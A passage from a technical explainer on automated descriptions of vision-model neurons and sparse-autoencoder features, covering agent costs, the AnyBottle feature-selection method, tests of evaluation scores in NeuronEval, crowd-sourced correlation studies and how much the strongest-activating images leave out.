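The costs include repeating the experiments for the neurons that had no description. At 65 cents per neuron, describing all 2,048 channels of the last block of ResNet-50 would cost about $1,300. CLIP-Dissect needs only minutes on one GPU, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that human raters scored its labels higher than MAIA's in both networks.

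They also tried three openly available models in place of GPT-4o: Llama 3.2 11B Vision, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and CogVLM2. All three did poorly. They failed to write working code, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the models were designed mainly to answer questions about pictures. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

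MAIA's interface may be part of the problem. MAIA has to fit each experiment into a single function, and later experiments can use only the results it logged. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, an agent that removes both restrictions and can also run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Choosing the features before naming them

MAIA investigates whichever neuron a user selects, even if the neuron has little effect on the network's output, and it intervenes only on images. Atkinson and Feucht (*Automated Interpretability*, course notes, 2024) argue that accurately predicting a neuron's activations is not enough, and they want tests that intervene on the neuron itself. One such test replaces the neuron's real activations with those the description predicts and measures how much the network's output changes.

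*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) finds the few features a classifier needs before naming them with an agent like MAIA. It builds a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on a set of concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone. The candidate concepts are the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder, which often number in the thousands. A second classifier, the teacher, uses the same underlying image model without the bottleneck and serves as the reference.

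AnyBottle adds one feature per round:

1. It finds the images on which the predictions from the current features differ most from the teacher's.
2. In those images, it locates regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck, and makes a shortlist of the features that are active there.
3. It scores each feature on the shortlist and adds the best one.

The score is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

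where cⱼ lists feature j's activations over all images, and R is the part of the teacher's output that the current features cannot explain. The score is high if the feature is active on images where the bottleneck's predictions are still wrong in a consistent direction. Dividing by the length of cⱼ prevents a feature from winning simply because its activations are large.

AnyBottle stops adding features when the bottleneck is almost as accurate as the teacher, or when new features no longer help. It then trains the final classifier to work with either all the features or only the first few, so that it can use fewer features for easy images than for hard ones. Stammer and colleagues say this leaves a few dozen features to name.

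An agent is affordable for so few features. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid, naming 50 features would cost $33 to $58, while naming 10,000 would cost $6,500 to $11,600. Stammer and colleagues prefer an agent to a single comparison with CLIP because the agent can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to color or shape. Oikarinen and colleagues expect agents to work better on sparse-autoencoder features than on ordinary neurons, because such features tend to respond to one thing, so the images that activate them most represent them better. They haven't tested this, since their study covers only neurons.

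The selection also partly addresses Atkinson and Feucht's objection, since every named feature contributes to the bottleneck's predictions. But the original classifier may not use the same features, because AnyBottle chooses them by how well they reproduce the teacher's output.

Stammer and colleagues treat the agent's names as a first pass that a person should check, which is feasible for a few dozen names but not for thousands. Even a correct name leaves questions for the person to judge. If the agent accurately labels a feature in a skin-lesion classifier "ruler", a doctor would still want to know why a ruler affects the diagnosis.

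## Which scores can tell a right description from a wrong one?

Two scores can rank the same descriptions in opposite orders. On a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, LINE beat Describe-and-Dissect on AUC but lost to it on correlation. To know which ranking to believe, researchers need to test the scores as well as the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using a framework called NeuronEval.

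### Four choices behind every evaluation

NeuronEval treats an evaluation as a comparison of two lists, the neuron's activations and the concept vector. Evaluations can differ in the score that compares the lists, the source of the concept labels, the granularity (one value per image, per pixel or, in language models, per token) and the probing dataset. The probing dataset should exclude the images used to produce the description, because a description can fit accidental features of those images.

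Most published evaluations fit this scheme, even though they look very different:

| Evaluation | Score | Source of concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of the strongest images | recall | human raters |
| Network Dissection | IoU, per pixel | labeled images |
| INVERT | inverse AUC | labeled images |
| CoSy | inverse AUC, mean activation difference (MAD) | prompts of generated images |
| MAIA's test on generated images | similar to MAD | prompts of generated images |
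| Linear Explanations | correlation | SigLIP |

Ordinary AUC treats the neuron's activity as the truth and measures how well the label predicts it, whereas the inverse AUC used by INVERT and CoSy treats the label as the truth and measures how well the activation predicts it.

Crowd studies usually measure recall because it requires fewer ratings. Raters judge only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, whereas most other scores need concept labels for the whole probing dataset, and most of its images don't show the concept.

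NeuronEval leaves out evaluations that compare a description with a reference sentence, as MILAN does with BERTScore. Oikarinen and colleagues consider these evaluations unreliable because the comparison assumes that each neuron has one correct description. A neuron may not have a single correct description if it is polysemantic or responds to a graphical pattern nobody has a word for.

### Deleting and doubling the labels

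Oikarinen and colleagues test a score by starting with a neuron's correct concept and damaging its labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds the label to randomly chosen images without the concept until the number of labels has roughly doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad.

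A sound score should fall in both tests. A fall counts if it exceeds 0.001 after the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each test's result is the share of neurons whose score falls.

Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, and a neuron's activation is 1 on those images and 0 on the others. Every score in the table below starts at 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall at every possible cutoff for the concept values in one number. MAD is the average activation on images with the label minus the average on images without it, leaving out CoSy's division by the standard deviation.

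| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| AUPRC | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.997 | 0.750 |
| MAD | 0.995 | 0.500 |

As in the pets example, recall cannot detect labels that are too broad, and precision cannot detect labels that are too narrow. Accuracy, AUC, inverse AUC and MAD fall in both tests, but sometimes by very little.

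### Why rare concepts cause the failures

The rarer the concept, the less accuracy falls when labels are wrong. For a perfect neuron whose concept appears in a share γ of the images, accuracy falls by γ/2 when half the labels are removed and by γ when their number doubles. If the concept appears in one image in 10,000, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0001. The change is so small because almost all the images neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, and each of them counts as correct. AUC has the same problem with extra labels, and inverse AUC and MAD have it with missing ones.

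F1 falls by a third in both tests, however rare the concept is. It ignores images where the neuron and label are both 0, so having more of them doesn't make the errors count for less. The difference between F1 and accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold of 0.001. A lower threshold would let accuracy pass when the concept appears in one image in 10,000, but accuracy would fail again for a still rarer concept.

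Concepts are often rare in practice. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that are rarely active.

### Which scores pass

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to simulated perfect neurons and to real units from eight settings. Six settings used vision models, including the last block of ResNet-50 and the output layer of a vision transformer, and two used language models. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table shows the averages for the real units.

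| Score | Fell with half the labels deleted | Fell with labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | fails |
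| MAD | 60% | 99% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |

Deleting labels at random lowers precision for roughly half of real neurons and raises it for about as many, a result no better than chance.

F1 and IoU count as one result because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so they always rank descriptions in the same order. Their average hides a weakness in the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where removing half the labels lowered both scores for only 57% of neurons. A likely cause is the cutoff for a "high" activation. If far fewer images pass the cutoff than show the concept, removing half the labels halves both the overlap and the number of labels, so F1 barely changes. Correlation needs no cutoff, and it fell for 99% of the same neurons.

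Results on the bird dataset CUB-200 support the explanation based on rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues used only concepts that appear in at least 5% of its images. AUC and inverse AUC each fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, but recall still failed completely.

Weighted pointwise mutual information, which CLIP-Dissect and MILAN use to choose descriptions, gave mixed results. Doubling the labels lowers this score only through its penalty for common concepts, so if the penalty's weight, λ, is small, the drop can be too small to detect. On real units, the score dropped 59% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using it for evaluation because the right λ is hard to know in advance.

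### Mixing top and random images

Correlation over a whole dataset is expensive to compute if a person or a large language model has to label every input. Researchers who describe neurons in language models often save money by labeling a small sample, half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. When they doubled the labels, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons, compared with nearly 100% on the full data.

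For the perfect neuron in the example above, doubling the labels adds about 100 wrong ones to 10,000 images, so a random image has a 1% chance of having a wrong label. The chance that none of the 25 random images has one is 0.99 to the power 25, or 78%. When that happens, the score stays at 1, because the strongest images all show the concept and so have no wrong labels either. An overly broad description therefore gets an inflated score, much as it does with recall.

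The same problem affects the F1 scores of Naghashyar and colleagues, even though F1 passes both checks on full data.

Sampling more of the images that activate a neuron most strongly is still a reasonable way to save money, as long as the calculation weights each image to correct for its chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues later did this in a crowd study that measures correlation.

### Why generated images favor narrow labels

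CoSy labels the generated images as showing the concept and the control photographs as not showing it, whatever they contain. When the description is "dog" and the control set is the ImageNet validation images, 5,900 of the 50,000 photographs are mislabeled, since ImageNet has 118 dog breeds with 50 validation images each. The concept vector therefore has missing labels from the start.

The evaluation needs a score that tolerates missing labels, as inverse AUC and MAD do, but such a score also tolerates descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. Each generated image of a dog ranks above all the photographs without dogs and about half of those with dogs, so the label "dog" gets an AUC of about 0.94. The label "spaniel" gets the same score, because generated images of spaniels activate the neuron just as strongly and the control set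 is the same for every label. If the neuron responds slightly more to spaniels, "spaniel" scores higher than "dog". Correlation over correctly labeled photographs would distinguish the two, because a label that covered only half of the dogs would score about 0.68, against 1 for "dog".

The scores that Kopf and colleagues chose are sensible for generated images, but a high score shows only that pictures of the described thing activate the neuron. It gives little information about what else activates it. MAIA's test on generated images has the same limitation, so it is unlikely to penalize the narrow descriptions that MAIA's instructions encourage.

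Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Another option is to have a model label every image, including the control photographs, so that if the description is "dog", control photographs of dogs count as matches.

### Ranking right and wrong labels

A score that passes the two checks responds to damaged labels, but it may still not give the right description the highest rating in a list. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units whose function they knew. In the simplest of their ten settings, the units are the output neurons of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the candidate labels are the 1,000 class names. They computed each score for every pair of neuron and label, close to a million pairs, of which about one in a thousand is correct. They then ranked the pairs by score and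 summarized the ranking with a number called meta-AUPRC, which is 1 if all the correct pairs rank above all the incorrect ones and close to 0 if the order is random.

The task is too easy to separate the scores when the list contains only class names, but differences appear once 400 broader categories and output units for them are added.

| Score | Class names only | With broader categories | Average of ten settings |
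|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

Recall performs very poorly because a broader category that includes the right class scores as well as the class itself. Its average of 0.67 is respectable only because several of the settings had few such categories. An evaluation on output neurons with a flat list of class names, like the one that gave CLIP-Dissect its 95% success rate, also has few of them, so it does little to reveal this problem.

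The two tests agree only roughly. Precision fails the missing-labels test but performs nearly as well as F1 in this one. Scores that use the full activations tended to do somewhat better than scores that reduce activations to zeros and ones, probably because no single cutoff suits every neuron.

AUPRC scored higher than correlation in all three ImageNet and Places365 settings where SigLIP supplied the concept labels, for example 0.75 against 0.70 with the broader categories. These settings are closer to how researchers evaluate hidden neurons, for which they seldom have human labels. The imperfect labels also lowered correlation's score a lot, since it had reached 0.94 on the same units with the dataset's own labels.

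### How much the checks prove

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two checks as necessary but not sufficient, and one score in their experiments illustrates this. The harmonic mean of recall and inverse AUC passed both checks on simulated neurons at every frequency. Its meta-AUPRC was 0.89 with the dataset's labels but 0.008 with SigLIP's labels for the same units.

Cosine similarity passes both checks and comes second in the ranking test, but it depends on the neuron's average activation. If the perfect neuron from the example above had an activation of 2 on its 100 images and 1 on all the others, its cosine similarity to the correct concept would fall from 1 to 0.20, while "picture", which fits every image, would score 0.995. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all the activations of units trained to detect bird features, the meta-AUPRC of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04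 according to their table (their text gives 0.99 and 0.01). No other score changed. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so it carries no information about what the neuron detects. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the average first and is otherwise the same calculation.

The missing-labels test also deletes labels at random, whereas a real description that is too narrow usually leaves out a particular kind of image. If the neuron responds weakly to those images, leaving them out can raise the correlation, as when "dog" overtook "pet" for the neuron that responded more strongly to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the same scores passed and the same ones failed. But they ran this version on a classifier's output layer, where training pushes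 each unit to respond to every member of its class. Hidden neurons may respond much less evenly.

There is less evidence from hidden neurons. The ranking test used only output neurons and units trained to detect a known concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily. The two checks included hidden layers of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, but there the "correct" concept was the class or broader category with the highest IoU. That choice could favor IoU and F1, though correlation did at least as well in both layers.

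### LINE's second score

Zaigrajew and colleagues added correlation to their evaluation of LINE because neither of CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, passes both checks, and because LINE's CoSy scores could have been inflated by the image generator that the two methods share. AUC and MAD agreed only weakly with correlation on LINE's labels, so a label that scores very well on generated images may be a poor predictor of the neuron's activations on real photographs. They suggest that a future version could search for labels using one of the scores that NeuronEval recommends, instead of the average activation on generated images.

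For the networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation test breaks one of NeuronEval's rules, because it computes the correlation on the same ImageNet validation images that LINE uses to rank its initial class names. Describe-and-Dissect normally uses these images too, so LINE may not gain an unfair advantage over it, but the correlations of both could be too high. Testing on photographs that none of the methods had used would give a cleaner comparison.

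## How well do automated descriptions match human judgement?

To compute a correlation, someone or something has to decide which images show the described concept. In the evaluation of LINE, SigLIP decided. People can do it too, and researchers have also asked people for other kinds of judgement. Their studies answer different questions:

- Does the description resemble what a person would write?
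- Do people accept the description when they look at the neuron's strongest images?
- If people mark the images that show the described concept, do their marks predict the neuron's activations?

A description can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the label "grass" would probably pass the first two and fail the third for the neuron that responds to grass near animals.

### Comparing words with words

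In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar MILAN's phrases were to those their annotators had written for the same neurons. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the generated words is a precision, the average over the human words is a recall, and BERTScore is the harmonic mean of the two. For one neuron in DINO, a person wrote "hands of a person" and MILAN produced "human hands". The phrases share only the word "hands", but the similarity of "human" and "person" also raises the score.

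BERTScores from different papers may not be comparable. Raw scores are high even for unrelated texts, so researchers often rescale them to put unrelated texts near 0. Bai and colleagues report 0.82 for MILAN and 0.83 for Describe-and-Dissect on the output neurons of ResNet-50, while Hernandez and colleagues report values around 0.3 for MILAN on hidden neurons. Probably only the lower values are rescaled.

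To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues left out one annotated network at a time and trained it on the rest. The table shows how closely three methods matched the human descriptions of the omitted network, and how closely the annotators matched one another. Compositional Explanations is a 2020 method that combines concepts from labeled images using "and", "or" and "not".

| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN | Annotators with one another |
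|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | **0.38** | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | **0.37** | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | **0.31** | 0.17 |

MILAN had an advantage in this test because the training data still included the same architecture trained on the other image collection. Agreement fell only a little in further tests without this overlap. MILAN scored 0.28 on ResNet152 after training only on AlexNet neurons, and 0.35 on AlexNet after training only on ResNet152 neurons. It scored 0.34 on the transformer DINO after training only on convolutional networks. It also scored 0.34 on the image generator BigGAN after training on classifiers, but 0.27 on classifiers after training on BigGAN.

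In the last column of the table, MILAN's phrases were closer to the annotators' than the annotators' were to one another, even though MILAN learned only from the annotators. This does not mean that MILAN describes neurons better than a person does. It tends to write short, common phrases, which are moderately similar to many others. Also, if the score counts only the closest of a neuron's three human descriptions, as is usual when there are several, MILAN had three chances to match, while an annotator compared with one other annotator had only one.

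When Bai and colleagues compared several methods' labels with the same human descriptions, using the label "depictions" for every neuron matched those descriptions better than any method did. They attribute this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, and conclude that the collection cannot serve as ground truth for comparing methods. Hernandez and colleagues present the agreement scores mainly as a check on the models inside MILAN, not as direct evidence that its descriptions are reliable.

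### Ratings of the strongest images

Oikarinen and Weng had people judge CLIP-Dissect's labels in two tests. In the first, two evaluators judged the labels of 500 random neurons from five layers each of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and ResNet-18, trained on Places365. They looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly and answered whether the label matched them, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655. It was highest in the first convolutional layer, at about 0.81 in both networks, and lowest in the third block of ResNet-18, at 0.41. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons and opposite answers for 2.4%.

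In the second test, crowd workers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for up to 200 neurons from each of the same layers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Three workers rated each label, and the average was 3.57. As a control, Oikarinen and Weng gave ten neurons per layer a random word from the concept set. These random labels averaged 2.61, which is surprisingly high. If 2.61 is the practical bottom of the scale, CLIP-Dissect's labels were about 40% of the way from there to 5.

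Bai and colleagues used the same scale to compare four methods. For each neuron, three workers each saw the ten images that activated it most strongly, with one description from each method, then rated all four descriptions and picked the best. The study covered 200 neurons in each of four layers of ResNet-50 and 50 in each of four layers of ResNet-18.

| Network | Measure | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
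|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | average rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | **4.15** |
| | chosen as best | 13% | 13% | 23% | **51%** |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | average rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | **4.14** |
| | chosen as best | 13% | 13% | 19% | **55%** |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead of about 0.5 to 0.6 points is probably too large to be noise. For comparison, CLIP-Dissect's average score on these four layers of ResNet-50 differed by 0.23 points between its own study (3.44) and this one (3.67).

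But the ten images favor Describe-and-Dissect, because Bai and colleagues chose them in the same way as the images it uses to write its descriptions. Like other ratings based on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, these ratings measure only recall.

### Marking images without seeing the neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues gave crowd workers a task that did not mention neurons. A worker saw 15 images with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle", plus advice to look up unfamiliar terms. The researchers then computed the correlation between the workers' marks and the neuron's activations. They chose correlation because it detects labels that are too broad or too narrow.

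Human evaluation is expensive. One task cost $0.06, or 0.4 cents per image, so having three workers mark all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for one description of one neuron.

A random sample would take less work but be almost useless for a rare concept. If the label "ground beetle" applies to 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no ground beetles, which would leave the correlation undefined.

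### Choosing 90 images out of 50,000

Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average over images, and each image contributes the product of its standardized activation and its standardized concept value. (To standardize a number is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.) A theorem on sampling states that the estimate varies least if the chance of picking an image is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. The concept values are what the workers are supposed to supply, so the researchers used SigLIP's guesses in their place:

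qᵢ ∝ |āᵢ · c̃ᵢ + 0.001|

Here qᵢ is the chance of picking image i, āᵢ is its standardized activation and c̃ᵢ is SigLIP's standardized prediction. The small constant keeps qᵢ above zero when the product is zero. The final estimate weights each image by (1/n)/qᵢ, where n is the number of images in the dataset, so an image 100 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 1/100.

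For example, if dogs appear in 100 of 10,000 images, the sampling might be tilted so that they appear in 45 of the 90 sampled images. To correct for this, each dog image gets a weight of 0.02 and each other image a weight of 1.98. The weighted share of dog images is then 45 × 0.02 / 90, or 1%, which is the true share.

In simulations and a small crowd test, this method needed about a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Without a model like SigLIP, sampling in proportion to the squared activation also helps, but less.

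### Combining raters who make mistakes

Crowd workers make mistakes, which distort the results most when the concept is rare. In the small crowd test, nine workers marked each image for ResNet-50 neurons with clear labels such as "lizard". About 13% of the marks disagreed with ImageNet's labels. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, since ImageNet gives each photograph a single class and a worker may notice a second object.

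At an error rate of 13%, workers looking for dogs in the 10,000 images above would correctly mark 87 of the 100 dog images and wrongly mark 1,287 images without dogs. The sampling weights increase the effect of such errors. In the sample of 90, one wrong mark on an image without a dog would raise the estimated share of dog images from 1% to 3.2%.

Averaging the workers' answers or taking a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule. They start with a prior probability that the image shows the concept, and update its odds with each answer. With a 13% error rate, a mark multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and a missing mark divides them by 6.7. They tried two priors. One is uniform, at 0.01 for every image. The other is SigLIP's estimate for the particular image, limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. By this rule, two workers'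 answers lead to the following probabilities that the concept is present:

| Answers | Uniform prior (0.01) | SigLIP prior of 0.001 | SigLIP prior of 0.5 | SigLIP prior of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark the image | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| One marks it | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Neither marks it | 0.0002 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

With the uniform prior, only images that both workers marked have much effect. Correlation ignores the scale of the values, so it matters little that the highest probability is 0.31 rather than 1. This is probably also why other values for the uniform prior gave almost the same accuracy.

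With the SigLIP prior, a confident SigLIP prediction outweighs the judgement of two workers who both disagree with it. In tests, the prior made the estimates more accurate, so a given error could be reached at about a fifth of the cost. But the result then mixes human and model judgement, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as a hybrid.

### Five methods compared

The main study covered 100 random neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the MLP in layer 11 of ViT-B-16, with one description of each neuron from each of five methods. It used 90 images per description and two workers per image, which cost $0.72 per description and $720 for all 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without their two techniques. Based on the small crowd test, they expected a relative error of about 16% in the estimated correlation for a single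 neuron-description pair with the uniform prior, and about 12% with the SigLIP prior.

The table shows the average correlations. Linear Explanations, which chooses a label to fit the neuron's whole range of activations, could use only one concept per neuron. The last row is the average of the two rows that use the uniform prior.

| Network | Prior | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
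|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | uniform | **0.178** | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.158 |
| | SigLIP | **0.211** | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| ViT-B-16 | uniform | **0.151** | 0.123 | 0.094 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| | SigLIP | **0.238** | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| Average of all four rows | | **0.19** | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average, uniform prior only | | **0.16** | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

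All the correlations are low. A label with a correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in its neuron's activations. The workers' mistakes explain some of this, but not most. When SigLIP supplied all the concept values instead of workers, Linear Explanations still averaged only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B-16. In these two layers, even the best one-concept labels leave most of a typical neuron's behavior unexplained.

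Describe-and-Dissect's large lead in the ratings nearly disappears here. On ResNet-50, it barely beats CLIP-Dissect with the uniform prior (0.158 against 0.150) and falls behind it with the SigLIP prior. On ViT-B-16 it comes last, possibly because the study used a single activation per image for the transformer, which left no map of positions to use for cropping.

Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did not beat simpler methods. They suggest that focusing on the images that activate a neuron most strongly makes descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations. They also think methods built on language models are less consistent, giving excellent descriptions of some neurons and poor ones of others.

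### What could tilt the ranking

Linear Explanations leads in every row, but the size of its lead is less certain than the averages suggest. The published average of 0.19 includes each rating twice, once with each prior, and using SigLIP's estimates as the prior widens most of the gaps. On ResNet-50, the lead over Describe-and-Dissect is 0.021 with the uniform prior and 0.045 with the SigLIP prior. The smaller gap could easily be chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. On ViT-B-16, the lead over CLIP-Dissect with the uniform prior is 0.028, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016.

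SigLIP also influenced the study in other ways:

- The version of Linear Explanations in the study used SigLIP's labels to choose its descriptions, so the SigLIP prior may favor it.
- A preliminary round scored by SigLIP decided which methods the workers would judge. MILAN and Network Dissection did poorly in it, so no one rated their descriptions.
- SigLIP guided the choice of images. This is the least worrying, because the weights correct for it on average. A poor guess by SigLIP makes the estimate noisier but does not favor a particular method.

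Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the ranking of the methods stayed stable between the SigLIP round and the human study, which would make SigLIP a cheap substitute for human raters. The rankings are identical on ViT-B-16, but on ResNet-50 Describe-and-Dissect rises from fourth of five to second when the human ratings are combined with the uniform prior. SigLIP therefore seems good enough to identify the best and worst methods, but not to rank those in between.

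The two leading methods come from the same research group as the study. Simple favoritism is an unlikely explanation, because Describe-and-Dissect also comes from that group and did much less well. But Linear Explanations may have an advantage because the group designed it to predict activations over their whole range, which correlation rewards, though there are good independent reasons to use correlation. The researchers also tested the labels on the same ImageNet images that most of the methods had used to find them, against their own advice in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

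The ranking may not hold for other layers or networks, because both layers are close to the output of an ImageNet classifier, where many neurons respond to kinds of animals and objects. Oikarinen and colleagues think methods based on Broden, such as Network Dissection, might do better in early layers or on networks trained on Places365. They also warn that crowd workers may favor simple descriptions, because few of them can recognize a specialist concept. Comparing descriptions of neurons in a medical model would probably require doctors.

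### People and a language model on two features

People can also do the whole task themselves, from writing a description to predicting activations with it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared people with a language model on this task, using features of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2's representations of bird photographs.

In the automated version, LLaVA 1.5 captions each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over an image. Gemma, a family of openly available language models, uses these captions and the feature's activation in each square of five strongly activating images to name the feature. It then predicts the activation in every square of ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. As a control in a related setup,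 Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, and the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry the information needed for the predictions.

The human participants did the same two tasks, but saw the pictures themselves, with each square's activation written on it as low, medium or high. Chiaburu and colleagues kept the 16 of 21 participants who gave a usable description of at least one feature. The study covered only two features because even these took people 25 minutes on average.

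| Feature | Gemma | Participants (average and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| tree branches | 0.66 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| water | 0.88 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |

Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both features. But most participants also named branches and water, so the gap came mainly from marking the squares. Participants had to rate 160 squares per feature on a three-level scale, and one complained that they couldn't tell two of the levels apart. This suggests that Gemma is more patient or more consistent at this task, not that it understands the features better.

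Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the scores image by image. Gemma and the participants tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62. This comparison covers only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. It also pools the two features, so part of the correlation may arise because water was easier than branches for everyone. The comparison excluded six other images in which the feature was not active in any square. Gemma correctly predicted no activation in four of these, and 7 of the 16 participants did so in all or almost all of them.

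These scores are much higher than the 0.19 that Linear Explanations reached, but they are not comparable with it. Half of the test images here were among those that activated the feature most strongly, which can inflate the score of an overly broad description. The two features also seem easier than most. Gemma's average over 200 features of the same autoencoder was 0.35, although on a finer activation scale. People and language models are most likely to disagree about features with no obvious name, and both of these features had one.

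## What do the strongest images leave out?

Most systems describe a neuron using between five and a hundred of the images that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng argue that these images are a poor basis for a description because they account for little of the neuron's effect on the model, and because images that activate the neuron less strongly often show something else.

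### Effect by activation range

Oikarinen and Weng measured each channel's effect in ResNet-50 by ablating the channels one at a time. For each ImageNet validation image, they recorded whether the prediction became right or wrong and how much the loss changed. They divided each change by the model's total over all images and averaged the two results. They then ranked the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

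| Strongest images included | Share of all images | Share of the effect, all layers | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

MILAN uses the 15 images in the first row, and CLIP-Dissect uses the 100 in the second. Fifteen images out of 50,000 could hardly account for much of the total effect, although each has almost nine times the effect of an average image. Even the top 5,000 account for less than a third of the total effect.

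The ablation method may exaggerate the importance of weak activations. Setting a channel to zero also removes its average contribution, which later layers adapted to during training, so predictions can shift even on images where the activation is ordinary. Replacing the activation with its average would have measured only the effect of its variation.

For some neurons, the weaker images show different things from the strongest ones, which makes the strongest images' small share of the effect matter more. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal bands and plotted which classes appear in each. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 has snow and skiing scenes in its highest bands and dog-like animals in lower ones. Descriptions from earlier methods covered only the snow.

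A chart showing the share of each image category at different activation levels needs a baseline. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet, so a band of weak activations will contain many of them even if the neuron ignores dogs. Only a share above about 12% suggests that the neuron responds to them.

### A weighted list of concepts

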